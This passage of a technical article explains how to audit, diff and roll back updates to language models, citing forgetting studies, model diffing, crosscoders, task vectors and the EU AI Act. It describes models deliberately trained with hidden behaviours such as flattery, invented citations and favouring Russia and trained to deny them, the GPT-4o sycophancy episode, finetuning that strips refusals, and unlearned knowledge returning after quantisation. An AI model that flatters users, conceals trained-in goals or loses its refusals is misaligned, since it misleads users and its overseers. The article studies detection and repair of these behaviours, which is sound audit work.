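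This correction may be too small. It assumes that the updated model is no more likely to fail on a question it once guessed than on any other. If the model still doesn't know the same 400 questions and guesses again, it will lose 400 × ¼ × ¾ = 75 answers by chance, nearly all of the 80. Real models often repeat their mistakes, which reduces this effect. Harmon and colleagues also did a count limited to cases in which two runs of each model agreed. The results correlated strongly with the corrected figures, and the overall trends were the same. Another check is to run the unchanged base model twice and count how many answers differ.

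They applied the method to nearly 30 pairs of released models, using tests that cover almost 100 subjects. The table gives the corrected average percentages of answers lost and gained. The last row is for a Llama model, and the others are for Qwen2.5 models.

| Update | 3 billion weights | 7 or 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 6.8 lost, 5.1 gained | 7.6 lost, 6.2 gained | 8.0 lost, 4.2 gained | 6.4 lost, 5.1 gained |
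| Continued pretraining on mathematics | – | 12.9 lost, 6.3 gained | – | – |
| Instruction tuning | 8.5 lost, 10.5 gained | 8.2 lost, 11.0 gained | 8.0 lost, 8.9 gained | 6.7 lost, 8.2 gained |
| Reasoning training, small data set | – | 7.7 lost, 9.1 gained | 5.3 lost, 7.2 gained | 3.9 lost, 6.2 gained |
| Reasoning training, large code set | – | 17.7 lost, 6.7 gained | 14.9 lost, 5.8 gained | – |
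| Reasoning training, large mathematics set | – | 28.8 lost, 4.2 gained | – | – |

During continued pretraining, each model lost more answers than it gained. The largest code model lost 6.4 percent of the answers, though its average score would have fallen by only one or two points. With instruction tuning, models gained more answers than they lost, probably because the tuning made existing knowledge easier to get at. Training on large reasoning datasets about a single subject caused the most forgetting, and mixed datasets generally caused less. Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning in reasoning training.

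Their finding that larger models forget less holds for instruction tuning and for the small reasoning set, but with continued pretraining on code, average forgetting does not fall steadily as models get larger. They also report high forgetting of "culture" in several models, though that category has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations.

Research on continual learning often reports more severe forgetting than this. A likely reason is that many earlier studies trained models on a sequence of narrow tasks, whereas Harmon and colleagues tested models that companies and research groups had prepared for release. Such developers can use broader data, and they are unlikely to release a model that is clearly damaged. The method of counting does not explain the smaller losses, since it usually finds more forgetting than a comparison of average scores does.

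A test can also mark a correct answer wrong because of its format. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on code sometimes stored the right answer in a variable and printed it, and a scoring program designed to detect a letter marked it wrong. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the answers newly marked wrong before concluding that the model has lost the knowledge.

### Beyond knowledge

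A model can keep its knowledge and still become less useful. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, divide what an audit should cover into three groups:

- **CAN** is what the model can do when prompted well. It includes knowledge, reasoning, use of a supplied text, and robustness to rephrased questions and other languages.
- **WILL** is what the model does by default, such as whether it answers or refuses, how much it covers and how long its answers are.
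- **HOW** is how reliably the model carries out instructions. It includes keeping to a format, using tools, remembering earlier turns of a conversation and citing sources.

The test set has about 19,300 examples from 28 existing benchmarks. Each result is a percentage change from the score of the model before the update. Other language models grade the answers for 14 of the 52 measures, and replacing one grader with another changed these results by only about one percentage point.

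Thede and colleagues trained seven chat models with 4 to 80 billion weights on legal or medical data. The two methods were supervised finetuning on 60,000 examples and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. The table shows some results for supervised finetuning on the legal mixture, averaged by model family.

| Measure | Group | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
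|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant points covered | WILL | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | WILL | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | WILL | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Following instructions | HOW | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

Default behaviour changed more than knowledge, which declined by 4.3 percent for Llama and 11.3 percent for Gemma. The loss of relevant points suggests that the shorter answers were often worse. Finetuned Gemma models were also 54.9 percent less likely to attempt a task that lacked some information.

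Common benchmarks can miss changes caused by an update. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on a knowledge test and an instruction-following test, but 16.4 percent lower on tests in other languages. Larger models were not consistently more stable, although they were in several of Harmon's comparisons.

In a controlled comparison on matched data, supervised finetuning lowered the measures by an average of 12.66 percent and preference optimization by 2.71 percent. Replacing the legal mixture with general instructions did not consistently help, so the subject of the data was not the main cause of the decline. Thede and colleagues did not test continued pretraining on raw text, but their results still suggest which abilities to check after it, especially since earlier studies of continued pretraining covered only a few of them.

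### Changes nobody thought to test

A fixed set of tests can find only the kinds of change its designers had in mind. Model diffing instead looks for any systematic difference between two versions of a model. Its simplest form compares the two versions' answers.

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave both versions of a model 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed. A program then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "the updated model gives riskier advice". A grader checked the hypotheses against 500 new prompts.

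One test of this method used models in which researchers had planted a known change. The first was a Qwen model finetuned on risky financial advice. The method found that the model gave harmful advice, although this hypothesis applied to only 3.4 percent of the new prompts. It also found that answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, which the trainers had not set out to teach. Another was a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The method missed this assumption because the model never expressed it in its answers to these prompts, but the method did find that the model now gave less detail and made more factual errors.

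With enough comparisons, some differences will appear by chance. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, therefore treat each hypothesis as a statistical test:

1. They group prompts by topic and collect answers from both models.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference.
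3. Another language model scores new answers by how well they fit the proposed difference, without knowing which model wrote them.
4. They accept the hypothesis only if the scores separate the two models, with a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The correction aims to keep the expected share of false findings among the accepted hypotheses at or below 5 percent.

In a test with 36 planted personalities, the method identified the right one in every run. These were easy cases, because the personalities came from an instruction in the prompt rather than from training. The researchers then applied the method to three real updates. The table gives the number of accepted hypotheses, averaged over three runs and rounded.

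| Update | Prompts about personality and values (135 hypotheses) | Openings of texts about people and groups (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts directly in the weights | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Training a model to forget Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Editing ten facts had surprisingly broad effects. One of the facts concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model tended to bring up Albania and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. It also justified harm and deception more often. A conventional test based on yes-or-no answers had found almost no change. The Harry Potter model seemed unchanged on questions about values, but it left more texts about people incomplete or got their details wrong.

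The choice of prompts therefore limits what this kind of audit can find. Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures, such as those of the models described earlier that misbehaved only when asked to answer in a Python format. In that case, the training data would have suggested the right prompt. An accepted hypothesis may also combine several claims, and the test does not establish that each is true. The cost is low, about 9 cents per hypothesis.

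### When the model denies the change

Some changes are harder to find because the model conceals them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, including flattering users, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

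The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent. That tool used another language model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model then continued as raw text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best text-based tools.

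The tools' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from 40,000 documents describing it, which resembles continued pretraining, and others had learned it from example conversations. For models trained on documents, the text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs. The hardest group had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession. For that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

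These success rates are generous, because the agent could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were false. Some tools misled the agent. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, it often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 percent. But none of the tools compared the model with its base version, so an auditor who has both can do more.

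### Comparing activations on unrelated text

An update can leave traces inside a model even when the prompt has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and updated models on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the hidden states in the middle layer:

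δ = average over texts of (h_updated − h_base)

This difference, δ, often revealed the subject of the update even on random web pages, where it should be close to zero if the update only changed how the model handles, for example, cake recipes. Minder and colleagues translated δ into the tokens that it makes more likely, and for a model trained on false facts about baking these included "culinary". They also added a multiple of δ to the hidden states while the model was writing, which made its text resemble the training data.

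They then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to identify what the model had learned. Across 33 planted changes in models with 1 to 32 billion weights, the agent identified the general subject or purpose in 91 percent of cases, using at most five questions to the models. An agent without the results did so in 39 percent of cases, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results gave a largely complete description of the change in only 30 percent of cases, and the agent without them in 1 percent.

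The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document concerns baking, the model can lower its loss by favoring baking-related text in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference along δ, the updated models got worse at predicting the finetuning text. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary text, so the trace had caused some forgetting. The trace resembles the shared shift in hidden states that made old facts inaccessible in Palit and colleagues' experiments.

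Mixing old text into the training data made the trace much weaker. When the data contained equal amounts of new and unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace, and training image-reading models on a domain left a partial one. The method therefore suits narrow updates without replay. After continued pretraining on well-mixed data, it may reveal nothing even if the model has changed a great deal.

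### Features that seem new

An average difference shows only what is common to many texts. Crosscoders, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, look for many separate changes at once. A crosscoder is a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features for both models. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as legal citations or refusals. For every token, the crosscoder approximates both hidden states with the same few active features:

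h_base ≈ Σ fᵢ bᵢ

h_updated ≈ Σ fᵢ uᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, which is zero for most features. The vectors bᵢ and uᵢ are the directions that represent the feature in the original and updated models. If both are substantial, the models share the feature. The update appears to have added the feature if bᵢ is practically zero, and removed it if uᵢ is practically zero.

Some features look new when they are not. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this happens, both because crosscoders are trained to use few features. The crosscoder can shrink bᵢ to zero even though the feature would help to describe the base model. It can also give a concept its own feature in the updated model while describing the same concept in the base model with a combination of other features. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the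 Inside* (2026), adds that updating a model can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that improved crosscoders still cannot distinguish this change from a new feature. It recommends treating every supposedly new feature as a hypothesis.

One way to test the hypothesis is to strengthen the feature artificially and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) required this test when comparing methods on ten models with planted changes. Its own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models, found a relevant feature in all ten. The best competing method succeeded on six, and two versions of a standard crosscoder succeeded on five and four. These figures show how many planted changes each method missed, but not how many of the features it reported were false.

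Crosscoders take far more work than comparing answers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of hidden states. But its method can compare models from different developers, which is useful when the exact base model is unavailable.

### What the weights show

The most direct comparison is to subtract the old weights from the new ones. If the difference is zero everywhere, the update did not change the model itself. Otherwise, the difference shows which layers changed and by how much. An auditor can use it to check a developer's account of the update. For example, if the developer reports merging one LoRA adapter of rank 16, the difference for each matrix should have rank 16 at most, apart from rounding. The difference can also reveal the intruder dimensions described earlier.

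The size of the weight change does not reliably indicate how much the model forgot. Harmon and colleagues divided the length of the weight change by the length of the original weights for several models. The table compares this ratio with their figures for lost answers.

| Model with 7 billion weights | Size of the weight change | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker | 1.8 percent | 12.6 percent |
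| OpenThinker3 | just over 20 percent | 8.4 percent |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 87 percent | 7.6 percent |

The code model's weights changed nearly 50 times as much as OpenThinker's, yet it lost fewer answers. Three models with different starting points are weak evidence by themselves, but the curvature formula implies that such cases can occur, because forgetting depends on the direction of a change as well as its length. One also can't tell the subject of an update from the weights without running text through the model.

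### Records and the law

Most of these methods fail if nobody has kept the base model. The other records are cheap to keep during training and difficult to reconstruct later:

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| Exact base checkpoint, tokenizer and prompt format | Comparing the two versions under equal conditions |
| Training data, with the share and order of each source | Choosing prompts that might trigger a hidden change |
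| Optimizer, learning rate schedule, number of steps and list of trained weights | Repeating the run, for instance without a suspect source |
| Checkpoints from during the run | Finding out when a change appeared |
| Every test prompt, answer and grade | Comparing answers question by question |

European law requires some companies to document their changes. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third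 of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with systemic risk.

The new provider's duties are limited to the modification. They include documenting the changes and the new training data, publishing a summary of that data and having a copyright policy. If the modified model poses systemic risk, the provider must also notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

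Few updates come near the threshold of a third of the original computation. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 6.1 trillion tokens, so training all its weights further would reach the threshold at roughly 2 trillion tokens. An update of 100 billion tokens would use less than 2 percent of the original computation. But an update far below the threshold can still need a thorough audit. For example, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples took almost no computation and made it comply with most harmful requests.

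## Can an update be undone?

A developer can reverse an update exactly if the old weights still exist, either in a saved checkpoint or beneath an unmerged adapter. Otherwise, the developer can only approximate the old model, either by averaging, adding or subtracting the weights of related models or by training the model again.

### Restoring the old weights

A developer can undo an update by loading the checkpoint saved before it. This returns every weight to its old value, so the update's gains are lost along with the damage. The model behaves as before only if the rest of the setup is also the same, including the tokenizer, the prompt format and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). To resume training from that point, the developer also needs the optimizer's saved running averages, or Adam will have to build them up again from zero.

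Removing an unmerged LoRA adapter is even simpler, because the original matrix W never changed and the program only has to stop adding the adapter's correction to it. But many developers merge the adapter into W so that the model runs without the extra computation. They can subtract the correction later, but the result may differ slightly from the original W because computers store weights with limited precision.

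The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight binary digits of each number, equivalent to between two and three decimal digits. Suppose a format keeps three decimal digits, the original weight is 0.00123 and the correction is 0.0456. The sum is 0.04683, which the computer stores as 0.0468. Subtracting 0.0456 gives 0.0012, which is missing the original's last digit. This happens when merging the correction into a weight makes it so much larger that the format stores it more coarsely. Other weights normally come back exactly, because the rounding in the subtraction cancels the rounding in the addition.

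In bfloat16, the error from one rounding is at most about 0.4 percent of the merged weight, so a single merge and removal probably has little effect on behaviour. But repeated merging can add to the error, and the developer can no longer be sure that the restored model is exactly the one that passed earlier tests. The developer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original weights.

### How OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update

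In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update used post-training rather than continued pretraining, but restoring an earlier version works the same way for both.

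OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

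OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem:

- Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users.

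The cause was also hard to isolate. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, likewise attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI could restore the whole previous version without first finding out which change was responsible.

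### Averaging old and new weights

A developer who wants to keep part of an update can average the two versions, weight by weight:

θ(α) = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

At α = 0 this is the old model, at α = 1 it is the new one, and at α = 0.5 every weight is halfway between its old and new values. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions. They finetuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and also tested it on five related sets that include sketches, paintings and unusual photographs. The table shows the percentage of images each version classified correctly.

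| Version | ImageNet | Average of the five other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| After finetuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Halfway between the two | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The halfway model did better than both others on both measures. The curvature approximation from earlier sections helps explain why averaging can work. If the old model is at a minimum of the old loss, forgetting grows with the square of the distance from it, so going halfway causes only a quarter as much forgetting as the full update. If the new model is at a minimum of the new loss, the same reasoning implies that the halfway model keeps three-quarters of what the model learned in the update. Both estimates assume that the update is small enough for the curvature to stay constant along the way.

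Averaging also depends on shared training, and a finetuned model and its base have most of their training in common. Wortsman and colleagues note that averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points gives a model no better than guessing, because the weights of one don't meaningfully correspond to those of the other.

These results come from image classifiers, and the evidence from language models is less encouraging. Harmon and colleagues took three updated models, each with 7 billion weights, and averaged each one with the version its developers had started from. OpenThinker improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Adding even a small share of the old weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights of these models had changed more than is usual in research on merging, which could explain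 the poor results. They also point out that earlier studies often merged eight or more models instead of two.

Thede and colleagues tested more elaborate methods in CapTrack, on a Llama chat model with 8 billion weights that they had finetuned on legal data. TIES keeps only the largest weight changes, and DARE discards most changes at random and enlarges the rest. With every method, using a larger share of the updated model improved legal performance but caused more drift in other abilities. A developer can use averaging to choose a balance between the two without retraining, but none of the methods removed the trade-off.

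In experiments on image models, *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that knowledge common to both models survived averaging well, but knowledge specific to one task did not. If language models behave similarly, averaging is more likely to restore a general skill that the update has weakened than a fact that only the old version retains. *Model Merging* (2026) describes how developers used averaging to recover the ability to follow instructions in models finetuned on animal sounds or robotics. It adds that this practice is common but that researchers have studied it less systematically than other uses of merging.

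The same formula can partly reverse assistant training. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) mixes a base model with its assistant version in steps of one-eighth. The idea came from an earlier experiment. Applying assistant training at less than full strength had improved answers to questions, perhaps because the training had made some of the model's knowledge harder to use.

### Adding and subtracting weight changes

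Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, treat the change made by an update as an object that a developer can add to other models or subtract from them. They call it a task vector:

τ = θ_finetuned − θ_base

θ_edited = θ + λ τ

Here θ is the model to edit, and λ sets the strength and direction of the edit. If θ is the finetuned model itself, setting λ = −1 restores the base model, apart from rounding. This is an ordinary rollback, and it requires either the old weights or a record of the difference between the old and new weights.

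A developer can also finetune a model on a behavior it already has, then subtract the resulting change in weights from the original model to weaken that behavior. Ilharco and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Large with toxic comments and compared the method with three other edits.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts, percent | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 16.4 |
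| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Finetuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Trained to raise its loss on toxic comments | 0.0 | over 10 billion |
| Random change of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |

Subtraction reduced toxic text more than finetuning on harmless comments did, and it did less damage to the model's handling of ordinary text. Training the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments destroyed it. In a similar test on the largest CLIP model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the eight target tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy on ImageNet, the control, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. The control tests covered only Wikipedia text and ImageNet, so they could have missed damage to other abilities.

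For continued pretraining, the most useful application is to restore assistant behaviour. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, start from a base model trained on new text and add the change that assistant training made to the original base:

θ_new chat = θ_continued + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Researchers trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens, mostly Traditional Chinese, and then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and its base model. GPT-4 rated the resulting model's answers to 80 questions from 0 to 10. The researchers also measured the share of unsafe answers to 200 prompts on each of several topics.

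| Llama 2 version | Answer quality | Unsafe answers, insults | Unsafe answers, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Base, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Base, Chinese text, Chinese instructions, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Chat model, Chinese text, Chinese instructions | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |

Adding the chat vector at the end worked better than training the chat model further. It requires no examples of assistant behaviour, which is useful when the original developer has not released any. In a separate test of 7-billion-weight models, a model finetuned on Chinese instructions scored 1.64 on English questions, one with the chat vector scored 7.04, and Meta's chat model scored 7.91.

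The method can also bring back unwanted behaviour. When Huang and colleagues added the vector to another Llama model trained on Chinese, only 20.9 percent of its answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Most were probably in English, the main language of Meta's assistant training. With the vector at half strength, 99.9 percent were in Chinese, but answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and the share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5 to 47.5 percent. Half strength worked well only after the model had also been trained on Chinese instructions. The researchers report that the vector preserved Chinese knowledge, but their test could hardly have detected a loss, because all the scores were between 25.9 and 27.3 percent and guessing among the four options would give 25.

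Later work applies the same arithmetic to other kinds of training. *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025) uses it to add reasoning training to Japanese models. *GIFT* (2026) describes methods that carry such differences from one version of a model to the next, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. To prepare for the merger, its own method weights the base model's training loss by the assistant model's confidence in each token, which makes the resulting adapter more compatible with the assistant.

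### Removing one update from a chain

Suppose a developer applies update A and then update B, and later finds a fault in A. The weights are

θ_AB = θ_base + Δ_A + Δ_B

Subtracting Δ_A leaves θ_base + Δ_B. This can differ from a model that received only update B, because Δ_B depends on where B's training started, and it started from a model that already contained A.

Subtracting an earlier update can leave a model with different weights than if the update had never been made. Suppose a weight starts at 0, update A moves it to 3, and update B requires it to be 5, so B adds only 2. Subtracting A's change leaves the weight at 2, although B alone would have moved it to 5. In a real model, B may also have reused features that A created or compensated for A's side effects, and those compensations remain after A's change is subtracted.

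Subtracting A is itself an update, so the curvature approximation also applies to it. If B's training ended near a minimum of its loss, the subtraction raises that loss by about

½ Δ_Aᵀ H_B Δ_A

where H_B is the curvature of the loss on B's text. The harm is small only if A's change lies in directions where that loss is nearly flat. Ilharco and colleagues found that the weight changes for different image tasks were usually close to perpendicular, and that adding two of them to one model preserved 98.9 percent of the performance of two separate models. But each of those changes started from the same base model, whereas B's started from A's result. The changes also overlapped more when the tasks were similar, as successive updates in one field would be.

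Zheng and colleagues tried something close to this subtraction in their experiment with invented people. Training on new people had quickly stopped the model from answering questions about the old ones, so they subtracted part of the weight change made in the earlier epochs of that training and kept the later changes. They tested many combinations of timing and strength for the subtraction.

| Method | Old questions, percent correct | New questions, percent correct |
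|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Subtraction, best result with new questions above 99 percent | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Subtraction, best average | 30.8 | 95.8 |
| Replay of 20 percent of the old data during training | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Subtraction recovered some of the old answers, but recovering more of them lowered accuracy on the new questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude from a map of the losses that no point along the training path was a good solution for both sets of questions.

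The reliable way to remove A is to return to the checkpoint from before it and repeat all of B's training, which requires B's data. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the cost. Thomson Reuters further trained all 397 billion weights of an open Qwen3.5 model. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000 in computing, out of about $40 million for the whole project. Repeating such a run is expensive but feasible for a company that has kept its data and software.

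Separate adapters avoid the problem if each one is trained on the same unchanged base model. The developer can then remove one without changing what the others learned. This no longer holds if the second adapter was trained with the first one attached.

### Is forgotten knowledge erased or only hard to reach?

A model that fails a question after an update may still have the answer in its weights. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, finetuning on half of the old questions let the model answer about 96 percent of the other half. Every person's details were invented, so the first half could not have supplied the answers to the second, and those answers must have survived the update.

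Refusals can return in the same way. Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack described in the section on safety, training the Llama 2 chat model on ten examples of an absolutely obedient assistant. The share of harmful requests it resisted fell from 100 percent to zero. They then had the original model write refusals to ten harmful instructions and trained the damaged model on these ten examples for ten passes, which raised the share to about 99 percent. This is strong evidence that the attack had not erased the ability to refuse. But the test used only harmful requests, so it would not have shown whether the model now refused harmless ones too.

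Psychologists have long used rapid relearning as evidence that a memory survives. For neural networks, this evidence is convincing only with a control, because a capable model may quickly learn material it has never seen. A fair test would give the same short training to a model that never knew the material, or test items left out of the retraining, as Zheng and colleagues did. Palit and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s and 1990s in which networks recovered forgotten associations after training on unrelated ones.

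Their own work suggests that the chance of recovery depends on when the loss occurred. At the low point of the collapse described earlier, for most of the old questions, their simplified network still ranked the right answer above every other answer from the same half of the list. Undoing the common shift at that point restored nearly all of these facts. The same correction helped less and less as training continued.

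Their edit of OLMo 2 1B, which removed one direction from each weight change, did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on new ones. How well such repairs work depends on what caused the forgetting. After training on Korean, Han and colleagues edited the output embeddings that had drifted, but this reversed less than 5 percent of the forgetting.

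The same uncertainty affects unlearning, in which developers try to remove knowledge from a model, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Brief finetuning on related material has restored much of what models had supposedly unlearned, and in some cases rounding the weights to 4 bits was enough. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so if unlearning changed a weight by less than the gap between two of them, the old and new weights may round to the same value.

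Other losses are permanent. When a model is close to its capacity, like some of the small ones that Marek and colleagues trained, new information has to replace old information, and no prompt or edit can recover what was lost. The developer would have to train the model on the old text again, which would displace some of the new information.

Large models with spare capacity are less likely to lose knowledge this way. A sudden drop early in an update is more likely to be a loss of access, especially if the new data share one format or have a narrow range of answers. A slow decline during a long update is more likely to be erasure. But both can happen in the same run. Even in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, about 4 percent of the old answers did not come back.

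### What a rollback costs

An exact rollback removes the good changes along with the bad ones. The withdrawn GPT-4o update, for example, was also meant to improve the use of memory and newer data. The Thomson model shows how much a developer can lose by rolling back. The table gives some of the scores that Chen and colleagues report for it and for the Qwen model they started from.

| Test | Qwen3.5, before | Thomson, after |
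|---|---|---|
| Legal tasks for AI agents | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness, a safety measure | 66.7 | 60.3 |

Going back to Qwen would recover 4 points in coding and 6.4 in robustness, but lose 15 points on the legal tasks and 22 on long documents. A law firm would probably keep the update and use another model for programming. If the lost ability is essential, the developer can repeat the update with more old data in the mixture.

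A rollback can also break things built on the updated model. A LoRA adapter is a correction to particular weights, and a rollback replaces those weights. If the adapter relied on features that came from the update, it may work badly or not at all. Methods that transfer weight differences from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 show that a correction can sometimes work on a neighbouring version, but the developer has to test each adapter.

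A changed vocabulary adds to the difficulty because the embedding matrices then have different sizes. When Huang and colleagues added Mistral's chat vector to a Chinese model with a different vocabulary, they had to leave out the input and output embeddings, and they used the vector at half strength. An adapter that includes trained embeddings for new tokens won't fit the restored model, which lacks those tokens. Its owner then has to retrain it on the restored model or keep running a copy of the updated one.
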